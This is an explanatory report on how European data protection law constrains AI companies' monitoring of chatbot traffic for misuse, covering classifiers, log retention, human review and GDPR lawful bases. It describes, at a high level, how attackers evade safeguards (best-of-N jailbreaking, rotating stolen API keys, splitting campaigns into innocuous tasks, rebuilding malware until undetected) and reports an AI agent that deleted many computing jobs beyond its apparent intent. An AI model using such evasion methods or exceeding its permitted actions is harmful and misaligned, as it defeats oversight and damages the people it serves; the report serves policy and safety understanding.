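# How European data protection law limits the monitoring of frontier AI models for misuse

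## What is misuse monitoring, and why does data protection law apply to it?

Misuse monitoring is the automated scanning, logging and human review of what people type into an AI model and what the model returns, to detect harmful use. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all do it. They look for people who want help with cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or child abuse, and for people trying to get around the models' safeguards.

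The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal information. It has applied since 2018 across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Britain and Switzerland have similar laws. The GDPR covers misuse monitoring, even though it has no rules written for chatbots, because it defines "personal data" and "processing" so broadly that scanning a conversation nearly always involves both.

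### One prompt, from the keyboard to the police

Suppose a woman in Lyon pastes three emails from a supplier's accounts clerk into a chatbot and asks for a fourth in the same voice, requesting payment into a new bank account. One of the emails mentions that the clerk is just back from an operation. The conversation would read the same whether the woman was preparing a fraud or running security training for her employer and needed a convincing fake for a drill.

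Her prompt first goes through a live classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its cloud, evaluates prompts and answers in real time and filters them against set thresholds. Anthropic runs real-time classifiers that block what it calls "uses of concern". This stage needs to hold the text in working memory only for a moment, and could in principle leave no record.

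Next the system blocks the request, answers it, or does something in between. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* describes responses ranging from modifying a prompt to blocking an account. If the score is high enough, the system may also create a flag, which is a record that an automated classifier judged a prompt, output or account to be a possible breach of the rules. The Lyon prompt might well score in the middle and be answered.

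The provider then usually stores the conversation in a log, along with data about the user. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts and uploaded files together with the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser type, device identifiers and the time of each request. It also infers a general location from the IP address. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists the model's answers and information about its "thinking steps". So the log of the Lyon request could hold the clerk's three emails, the fake fourth, an account linked to a name and email address, and an IP address that places the user in or near Lyon.

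How much a provider logs depends on the product. Google Cloud, the arm of Google that sells computing to businesses, runs three different regimes:

- For most of Google's own models, it may log a customer's prompts if a classifier has detected suspicious activity.
- For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses without waiting for suspicion, but the logs stay inside the customer's own environment.
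- For other companies' models in its "Advanced AI" class, which include Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT families, it logs every prompt and every response, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption.

Logging on suspicion and logging everything are very different things to justify under a law that limits collection to what is necessary.

A later scan reviews the log. Anthropic uses more powerful "offline" classifiers for this, to find attempts to defeat its safeguards. They can be slower because nobody is waiting for a reply. The scan can also look across many requests at once. Forty fake emails in the names of forty suppliers, all from an account opened that morning, are much less ambiguous than a single fake supplier email. OpenAI uses IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse, and also receives data from outside security and safety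 partners. This stage depends most on knowing who sent each request, because without an identifier linking the forty requests, they would seem to come from unrelated people.

If something still looks wrong, a person may read it. According to Google's *Additional usage policies*, which cover developers who build on Gemini, authorised employees assess flagged content and confirm or correct the classifier's verdict. The record then contains a human judgment as well as a score. Microsoft also uses human reviewers for the OpenAI models on its cloud, but they can get access only through secured workstations, and a manager must approve each request. Consumers can't switch off human review. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers may help to "protect Google, our users and the public" even when the user has turned off saved activity or chosen a temporary chat. It does disconnect chats from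 the user's account before sending them to outside contractors.

Users can lose their accounts over a confirmed breach. With developers, Google starts with an email, then moves to usage limits, suspension and, as a last resort, account closure. To enforce a ban, a provider needs a record of whom it banned, so it keeps some data after the account is closed. OpenAI retains information about accounts that violated its policies, and may keep the banned content even after the user asks for its deletion.

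The last stage, which few conversations can be expected to reach, is disclosure to the police or another authority. OpenAI reserves the right to share data with government authorities and "industry peers" if it determines, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms or the law. Anthropic's reworded clause took effect on 8 July 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, has compared it with the old one. The new clause allows disclosure on grounds that include Anthropic's good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Both companies' clauses permit disclosure without requiring it, and neither comes with figures on how often the company uses it.

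### The GDPR in working terms

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The law places most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions, has fewer duties. When someone uses a chatbot as a private consumer, the provider is the controller. When a business buys access, the business is usually the controller of what its staff and customers type, and the provider is its processor.

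Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent, so the provider needs a legal ground for scanning the prompt and has to tell the user that it scans. If the provider collected data to catch fraud, purpose limitation bars it from using that data for an incompatible purpose. Data minimisation restricts the Lyon log to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation restricts how long the provider may keep it in a form that identifies anyone. Personal data must be accurate, and a flag marking the woman as a probable fraudster is inaccurate if she really does run security training. The provider must also keep the data secure and, under the accountability principle, be able to prove that it complies.

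Monitoring has the most difficulty complying with the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation. Pattern detection generally improves with more requests and a longer history, but these principles limit how much personal data a provider can use and how long it can keep it.

The controller also needs a lawful basis, one of the six in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. For misuse monitoring, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cite legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's reasons against the person's rights. They also cite other grounds, and ConductAtlas's comparison shows that Anthropic added vital interests in July 2026.

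Each country has a data protection authority that enforces these rules. It can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the principles, the lawful basis requirement, people's rights or the rules on sending data abroad. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. Lesser failings, such as inadequate security measures, carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, again whichever is higher. The authority can also order a company to change or stop what it is doing with the data. For a safety team, such an order may be a more serious threat than a fine, because a company can pay a fine and continue monitoring.

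A company cannot avoid the GDPR by moving its servers to California. Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any company with an establishment in the EU when it processes data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers companies with no European presence if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Nationality is irrelevant, so an American student on exchange in Lyon has the same protection as a French one.

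### Why a chat log is personal data

The simplest reason data protection law applies is that a log entry with a user's name, email address or account number relates to an identifiable person, whatever the text is about. Even without an account, an IP address can be enough. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the user's name from the internet provider.

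The classifier's score also counts as personal data. The same court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments about a person. A score of 0.8 for "fraud" next to someone's account looks like the same kind of assessment, even though a machine produced it.

Conversations with a chatbot can also contain personal data about people other than the user. The clerk in the Lyon example has no account with the provider, has probably never seen its privacy policy, and has no idea that its logs contain her emails and a remark about her operation. These are still her personal data, and the remark is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Google acknowledges that Gemini processes data about other people when, for example, a user asks it to summarise an email from a named contact.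 Anthropic's July 2026 policy, in ConductAtlas's copy, makes users responsible for having the necessary rights to whatever they put in. That clause may determine who is responsible as between Anthropic and the user, but it can't take away the clerk's rights, since she never agreed to it. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice about her brother commits no breach, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the chatbot.

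The model's answers can be personal data even when they are false, such as when the chatbot invents a criminal record for the clerk. According to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of an EU-hosted training course, slander generated by a model is personal data because it concerns an identifiable person, and its accuracy is a separate question to be considered afterwards.

Data protection law can still apply to a log after a company removes the user's name. When Anthropic's systems flag content, the company separates it from the user's ID before using it to train its safety models, but Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows it to reconnect the two to enforce its rules against the person responsible. Under the GDPR, such data are pseudonymised, meaning that the company can tie them to a person only with additional information that it keeps separately. They remain personal data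 in the hands of a company that can restore the link. Only anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, and data are not anonymous if anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Google Cloud turns some of its logs into what it describes as "anonymized shingles", which are short overlapping runs of text that help a program to compare documents. Whether they are anonymous under the GDPR depends on how Google makes them. A run of five words that includes the clerk's full name would not be.

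Some traffic contains no information about anyone, such as a request to sort a list of numbers sent through a company's account with no user identifier. But a provider can't know that without looking at the traffic, which often includes identifiers by design. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises business customers to store an ID with each request and to consider assigning IDs to their users, so that they can trace violations to individuals.

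Data protection law applies even when a company scans a prompt in memory and keeps no copy. Article 4 defines processing as any operation on personal data, automated or not, and its examples include collection, consultation, use and erasure as well as storage. Running the Lyon prompt through a classifier is a use of it. Scanning without storing makes some of the rules much easier to satisfy, especially storage limitation, but the provider still needs a lawful basis and still has to tell people about the scanning.

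### Which company answers for the log

For consumers in the EEA, the controller is generally a company in Dublin. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for the EEA and Switzerland, and its San Francisco company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, for everyone else, including people in Britain. Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited for the EEA, Switzerland and Britain. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* named the American parent, Anthropic PBC. Google states that Google Ireland Limited provides Gemini in the EEA and Switzerland and that Google LLC provides it everywhere else, but does not use the word "controller" in that passage. In the disclosure for its Meta AI app, Meta names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the company that shares the information it collects with the rest of the group.

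The choice of entity matters because of the one-stop shop, under which a company deals chiefly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. That authority leads on any processing that crosses borders. The other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles disputes they cannot resolve among themselves. For the companies above, the lead is normally Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Its handling of Meta's plan to train AI models on Europeans' data illustrates the procedure, though that case did not concern monitoring. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*, the regulator reviewed the plan, took in feedback from the other authorities and made recommendations, after which Meta gave users longer notice and an easier form for objecting.

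Any national authority can act directly against a company that has no main establishment in the EU. OpenAI was in that position in 2023, when Italy's authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. OpenAI switched to its Irish company on 15 February 2024, according to iubenda's *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*, a guide from a seller of compliance software. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* presented the change as an effort to ward off such scrutiny. Apple, Google, Meta, TikTok and X had already made the same move, according to Techzine's *OpenAI’s new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns*, which found only five job openings at the new office.

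The size of the office could affect which authorities can act. In a February 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how to process the data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If the decisions are made outside the EU, there is no main establishment and the one-stop shop does not apply. If it turns out that the rules for scanning and logging are set in San Francisco and Dublin merely adopts them, an authority in Paris or Rome could argue that it is free to proceed alone.

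Each stage that the Lyon prompt went through raises a different part of the GDPR most sharply, though lawful basis and transparency apply throughout.

| Monitoring stage | GDPR rule it meets | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | Lawful basis (Article 6) | Whether a company may scan everyone in order to find a few |
| Block or answer | Fairness and accuracy (Article 5) | What a wrong score does to an honest user |
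| Stored log | Data minimisation and storage limitation (Article 5); special category data (Article 9) | How much to keep, for how long, and what to do about health, politics or religion |
| Later scan across requests | Purpose limitation (Article 5); right to object (Article 21) | Whether logs may serve new uses, such as training classifiers |
| Human review | Security (Article 32); transfers (Chapter V) | Who may read the text, and from which country |
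| Account ban | Rights of access and correction (Articles 15 and 16); limits on fully automated decisions (Article 22) | Whether the user can learn the reason and contest it |
| Report to the police | Lawful basis (Article 6); data on criminal offences (Article 10) | When a private company may pass on a suspicion |

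## Why do AI companies want to keep what users type?

AI companies keep prompts and answers mainly because some misuse shows only when several requests are read together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff might ask either question, but a stranger who asks one after the other could be preparing a break-in. A live classifier that scores each request and then discards it cannot connect the two.

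Logging for this purpose isn't new. Developers' software sends requests to a model through its API (application programming interface), and providers commonly log that traffic. Willison (2024), in *Preview*, quoted an email in which Google told developers it would log the prompts and responses of paying Gemini API customers starting 13 December 2024. Google called such logging standard across the industry. Businesses with sensitive data could often negotiate an exception, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that exception for its most capable models.

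### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under the exception, called zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Anthropic announced at the launch that it would keep all traffic on "Mythos-class" models such as these for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that a company with ZDR in its existing contract lost it for any traffic it sent to these models, and could not opt out.

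Anthropic calls the models under this rule "covered models". Its *Covered Models* lists six as of 9 November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) keep it for other Claude models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives two main reasons for keeping what users type. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. A variation that succeeds has, by definition, passed the live classifier, so the best evidence against the attacker is the failed attempts around it. The second reason is large operations such as state espionage and data extortion, in which the attacker breaks the work into many ordinary-looking tasks.

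Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report added a third argument, that a criminal who steals a customer's account or API key can use it to attack that customer. The account has a good reputation and the requests may look like routine technical work, so the provider has to detect the thief by a change from the account's normal behaviour, which requires some record of earlier activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes this as the more grounded argument.

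Storing data could also benefit honest users, because Anthropic wants to use it to find and reduce false alarms. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. If a classifier wrongly flags the woman in Lyon who is preparing a security drill, a reviewer who can read her whole conversation is more likely to clear her than one who sees only the classifier's score.

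Anthropic paired the rule with limits on access. Under the June wording, employees could open a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do this, and their tools prevented copying, downloading or exporting. A tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety.

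Anthropic has since loosened the wording of its policy. In June, it said it would delete data after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the current version, widens the first exception to anything that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. A classifier can flag data without the human decision that an investigation would probably involve. Anthropic describes these cases as rare, but if the classifiers that trigger in less than 5% of sessions also decide what it keeps, it could be keeping data from nearly 5% of sessions. The current version also no longer mentions the tools that prevent copying, though Anthropic may still use them.

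### How long each company keeps conversations

AI companies often keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumers, allows the company to keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for businesses. Anthropic can therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation, and during that time nobody can check whether the score was right.

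OpenAI and Google have no single equivalent retention period. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows longer storage for "security or legal obligations" but gives no maximum. Google's periods vary widely by product.

| Product | Usual period | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps for consumers (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | If flagged, up to 2 years for text and 7 for scores |
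| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days, or none under ZDR | The same 2 and 7 years if flagged |
| Covered models, all platforms (Anthropic) | At least 30 days by default | Safety investigations, flagged content or legal duty |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Security or legal obligations |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days, or none under ZDR | Legal duty, or where reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
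| Gemini app (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with saved activity off | Up to 3 years for chats that a person has reviewed; longer for abuse prevention |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | No longer period in its abuse-monitoring policy |
| Google's standard models on its cloud (Google Cloud) | No routine abuse log | Up to 90 days for prompts logged on suspicion |
| "Advanced AI" models on Google's cloud (Google Cloud) | Up to 30 days for all traffic | Depends also on the model developer's terms |

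Large customers often get better terms. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from logging on suspicion of misuse. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs, but can withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers after giving written notice. It may then store content its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

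### What a longer history adds

An example with invented figures shows why a provider would want a longer history of each user's requests. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. Acting on a single flag wouldn't work, because over 40 requests 87% of attackers would get at least one, but so would 33% of ordinary users.

The provider could instead wait for three flags. If each request has the same independent chance of being flagged, the number of flags follows the binomial distribution. The chance of at least *k* flags in *n* requests, each flagged with probability *p*, is 1 minus the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests out of *n*. An attacker who sends 40 requests has about a 13% chance of no flags, a 27% chance of one and a 28% chance of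 two, which leaves a 32% chance of three or more.

| Requests in the history | Flags needed | Attackers caught | Ordinary users wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 87% | 33% |
| 40 | 3 | 32% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 10 | 99.6% | 0.8% |

The same mediocre classifier misses two attackers in three when it has 40 requests from each user but almost none when it has 400, and its false-alarm rate barely changes. Over 40 requests, the attacker averages two flags and the ordinary user 0.4, a difference small enough for chance to erase easily. Over 400 requests, the averages are 20 and 4, and chance rarely erases a difference that large.

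At a rate of 0.8%, a system monitoring a million ordinary users and 100 attackers, each with 400 requests, would flag nearly 7,800 honest people along with almost all the attackers. Only about one in eighty flagged accounts would be malicious, so somebody would need to look more closely before banning anyone. Flags on a real user's requests also aren't independent of one another. A professional security tester might trigger the classifier as often as an attacker does, and a longer history would only make the system more likely to flag the tester by mistake.

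The provider could do all of this without keeping any of what users typed. It could delete each prompt after scoring it and store a running count with the account. The count would still be personal data, but it would reveal far less than 400 conversations would.

A count of flags isn't enough if the classifier was wrong or switched off, because the provider then needs the text to scan again. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran traffic from its human-feedback contractors, some 50,000 people, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of flags, so a count would have recorded nothing. Anthropic still had the transcripts and rescanned them with a newer model. Excluding deliberate safety tests, it flagged 62 transcripts out of about 133 million exchanges and found no evidence of concerning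 misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quoted the company's admission that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. The case supports keeping text, but not for 30 days in particular, because the gap lasted eleven months and a 30-day log would have preserved only the last month.

Investigators also need text to work out what someone was trying to do. In another incident in the Risk Report, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody had logged the session. Both incidents involved Anthropic's own staff and contractors, whose traffic is easier to justify storing than customers' traffic.

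The legal argument over necessity depends heavily on whether a company needs the text itself or only a count. If it needs only to notice that an account keeps triggering its classifiers, a count is enough and less intrusive, so storing everyone's conversations is hard to call necessary. The company has a better case if it can show that it rescans old text or that its investigators open it, and how old the text usually is at that point.

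### Campaigns spread over many requests and accounts

The most direct evidence for retention is a sentence in Anthropic's Risk Report. As rud.is paraphrases it, the company has seen attacks through compromised customer accounts and caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist built a scanner to find API keys that companies had accidentally exposed, then rotated between the stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The operation ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.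 Counting flags per account would have been a poor way to detect this, because the attacker's flags were spread over several accounts and mixed in with honest use.

A Russian-speaking criminal group tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over the vendor's API keys, then switched its attacks to those keys. From the same infrastructure, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Because each attempt involved a single company, only someone who could compare the attempts would notice the repetition.

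Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That whole episode could fit in a 30-day log but not a seven-day one. Another affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At that speed, even a short log would capture most of the attack, but the provider would have to analyse it almost immediately to stop any of it.

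Espionage groups divided their work by task. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students, targeted around fifty organisations. They ran separate streams of work to reverse-engineer security products, write malware and scan foreign government networks. Plenty of legitimate researchers reverse-engineer security products, so that stream would look much less suspicious on its own. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

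OpenAI works in much the same way. In its October 2025 threat report, quoted by Gizmodo, it said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It had shut down more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reveals how it's battling scammers, spies, and sadbots*.

These cases make it plausible that linking requests matters, but they are weaker evidence for the June rule. Anthropic describes what the attackers did in much more detail than how it first noticed them, so a single glaring request may have started some of the investigations. The cyber campaigns ran on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover, and Anthropic caught the campaigns with the data it already stored. It reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to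 train a competing one. That could mean that the safeguards work, that attackers make do with cheaper models, or that some misuse has gone unnoticed.

Published totals of banned accounts don't show whether storing users' text helps companies detect misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025 but doesn't link that total to any method of detection. In a separate study of cyberattackers' techniques, Anthropic analysed the 832 banned accounts for which it had enough detail. No company appears to have published the figures needed to test the case for retention: how many attacks it found only because it had stored the text, how old that text was, and how many of the same attacks a running count would have caught. There also seems to be no published calculation behind the 30-day retention period, or behind Google's periods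 of 55 and 90 days.

### Objections from customers

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In the Risk Report, quoted by Axios, the company accepted that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Much of the criticism was about the policy's wording and details. A commenter in lebovic's thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, read the promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases" as permission for Anthropic to keep data for as long as it liked. The commenter also pointed out that "all traffic" can include nearly all of a company's codebase when a coding agent works through it. The vendor JetStream Security was puzzled that Anthropic listed the logging of staff access as a new protection, because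 this left unclear what Anthropic had done before.

Customers also got conflicting accounts of where their data would go. On its June page, Anthropic told users of Amazon's Bedrock service that retained data would stay in their environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud. Amazon warned in its launch notice, quoted by TomAnthony in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". The difference matters to a bank that has to account for every company holding its clients' data.

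Stored conversations can also end up in a lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to explain to its users what the order meant for their data. Such an order can override a provider's promise to delete chats after 30 days, but a provider can't preserve or hand over conversations it never stored.

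Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Willing attributed this partly to the GDPR. The GDPR has no general ban on storing prompts for 30 days, but a hospital or law firm that can't justify the storage to its own regulator may reasonably decide not to use the models.

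OpenAI used the dispute to offer an alternative. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it agreed that some of the most serious risks appear only across multiple interactions, but denied that its staff needed access to the text to find them. Within about two weeks, Anthropic also changed course. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it announced a system that can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud, and it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready.

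That concession weakens the argument that Anthropic must keep every customer's text. Anthropic can reply that it chose who was eligible, limited the exemption to their internal business use, kept its live classifiers running and can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it. But its argument about stolen keys applies to trusted companies too, because a thief who takes over an exempt account also gets the exemption.

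## On what lawful basis may a company monitor its users?

Of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, legitimate interests is usually the only one that can support routine misuse monitoring. A provider needs its own basis even when it monitors a business customer's traffic. It is normally the customer's processor, but if it decides to keep prompts for its own safety purposes, Article 28 makes it a controller for that storage.

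The GDPR doesn't rank its six lawful bases. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers how the GDPR applies to AI models, leaves the choice of basis to the company. But each basis has conditions, and monitoring rarely meets them for five of the six.

### Why the other five bases mostly fail

**Consent** must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. An attacker would refuse it, or withdraw it before an attack. If a provider turns away everyone who refuses, the consent is hardly free. Users also can't consent for other people, such as the accounts clerk in the Lyon example, whose emails went into the prompt without permission.

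**Contract** covers what a company must do to perform its agreement with the person. The Court of Justice read this narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining users' data from other websites and apps. The processing must be objectively indispensable to the service promised, and mentioning it in the terms of use isn't enough. AI companies would struggle to show that safety logs meet this test, because they already serve some customers without them under zero data retention (ZDR). Contract is a better fit for the chat history in a consumer app, which users expect to find when they return. It doesn't cover keeping a chat for safety reasons after the user has deleted it.

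A company can rely on **legal obligation** only if the duty comes from EU or member state law. Neither a US duty to report images of child abuse nor a US court order to preserve chats qualifies. Whether the EU's AI Act creates a suitable duty is a separate question.

The **vital interests** basis concerns threats to life, and would suit a conversation in which a user says he is on his way to kill his sister. In the Meta case, however, the Court refused to let a commercial company rely on this basis in a purely abstract and preventive way. The vital interests clause in Anthropic's privacy policy could support an urgent call to the police, but probably not storing every user's data for 30 days.

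A body can rely on **public task** only if the law has given it that task. The Court thought it unlikely that Meta had been given such a task. An AI company that looks for people developing biological weapons may be doing the public a service, but it does so on its own initiative.

### Which interests count

A company can rely on legitimate interests only if it meets three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, its own or a third party's; the processing must be necessary for that interest; and the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, set out the same conditions. Under the Board's general guidelines on legitimate interests, adopted in October 2024, a company should assess whether it meets these conditions, and document the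 assessment, before it starts processing.

The standard for what counts as a legitimate interest is low. KNLTB, the Dutch tennis association, sold members' details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The Dutch authority fined it €525,000, arguing that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it. In October 2024 the Court of Justice rejected that argument and held that a commercial interest can count as long as it isn't contrary to law. The ruling didn't settle the case in KNLTB's favour, because the sale also had to be necessary, and that was hard to show when the association could have asked its members first.

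Monitoring for misuse has a stronger claim to be a legitimate interest than selling tennis players' phone numbers. The GDPR's recitals, which help to interpret its articles, recognise two similar interests. Recital 47 covers processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud, and Recital 49 covers network and information security, such as stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. The EDPB opinion adds two possible interests specific to AI, which are developing a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system.

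None of these fits perfectly. Recital 49 is mainly about a company protecting its own systems and services. It applies fairly naturally to a thief who uses a stolen API key, because the thief is attacking the provider's service. But when a paying customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's network needs protection, while the provider's is working as intended. The provider can still cite its own interest in not supplying criminals, and it can cite the hospital's interest because Article 6 allows for the interests of third parties. A general wish to make society safer is a weaker interest to cite. The more precisely a company defines its interest, the easier it is to judge what data it needs to collect.

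In the Meta case, the Court also held that a private operator such as Meta cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with law enforcement and help prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because this aim is unrelated to its commercial activity. Such processing would have to be based on a legal obligation instead.

An AI company should therefore avoid justifying its logs as a resource for the police. It can scan the same conversations to stop people misusing its own product, because that purpose is closely related to its business. The ruling probably doesn't prevent it from reporting a crime it discovers while doing so. Under Recital 50, telling the authorities about possible criminal acts in individual cases counts as a legitimate interest. The ruling and the recital are consistent if a company may report crimes it finds but may not collect everyone's data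 for that purpose. Nobody has tested this reading on AI logs. Article 10 also gives extra protection to data about suspected crimes.

### How much monitoring is necessary

Under the Meta ruling, processing is necessary only if the company has no reasonable way to achieve its purpose just as effectively while intruding less on people's rights. The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest but told the German court to check whether Facebook's internal security required data from outside Facebook.

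An earlier case about security cameras better shows how the test works. In 2019 the Court considered a Romanian apartment building whose owners had installed cameras in the shared areas after burglaries and thefts. They had first tried an entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards, and its failure to stop the crimes helped to show that the cameras were necessary. The Court still wanted the owners to consider whether the cameras could run only at night, or could blur areas that didn't need watching. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to try detection without stored text first, then store only the kinds of traffic where that had failed.

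The law is less clear about how well an alternative must work. If it has to be "just as effective", a company will nearly always be able to justify keeping more data, because a full log reveals at least as much misuse as a partial one. But the EDPB opinion also quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents, who argued that an alternative need not be the most effective one and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Advocate General Rantos wrote in the Meta case that processing isn't necessary merely because it is useful to the company.

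Advocates general's opinions don't bind the Court, and the wording of the Meta judgment is closer to the companies' position. But because that wording includes "reasonably", an authority could accept that a full log helps catch slightly more attackers and still find it unreasonable to store millions of people's conversations for that small gain.

### How the balance works

The final condition requires weighing the benefit of monitoring against its effect on people. According to the EDPB, authorities may consider how private the data are, how much the company collects in total and per person, whether it combines them with other data, and whether the people affected are children or otherwise vulnerable. They may also consider the possible consequences for those people and how likely they are. For example, a person could lose an account they need for work, or a reviewer could read their confession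 about their marriage.

Surveillance can affect people even if nobody reads what they write. The opinion warns that large-scale, indiscriminate data collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. That passage is about collecting training data from the web, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to private conversations. Someone may decide not to ask about a drug overdose, or how a virus spreads, if the question goes into a safety log.

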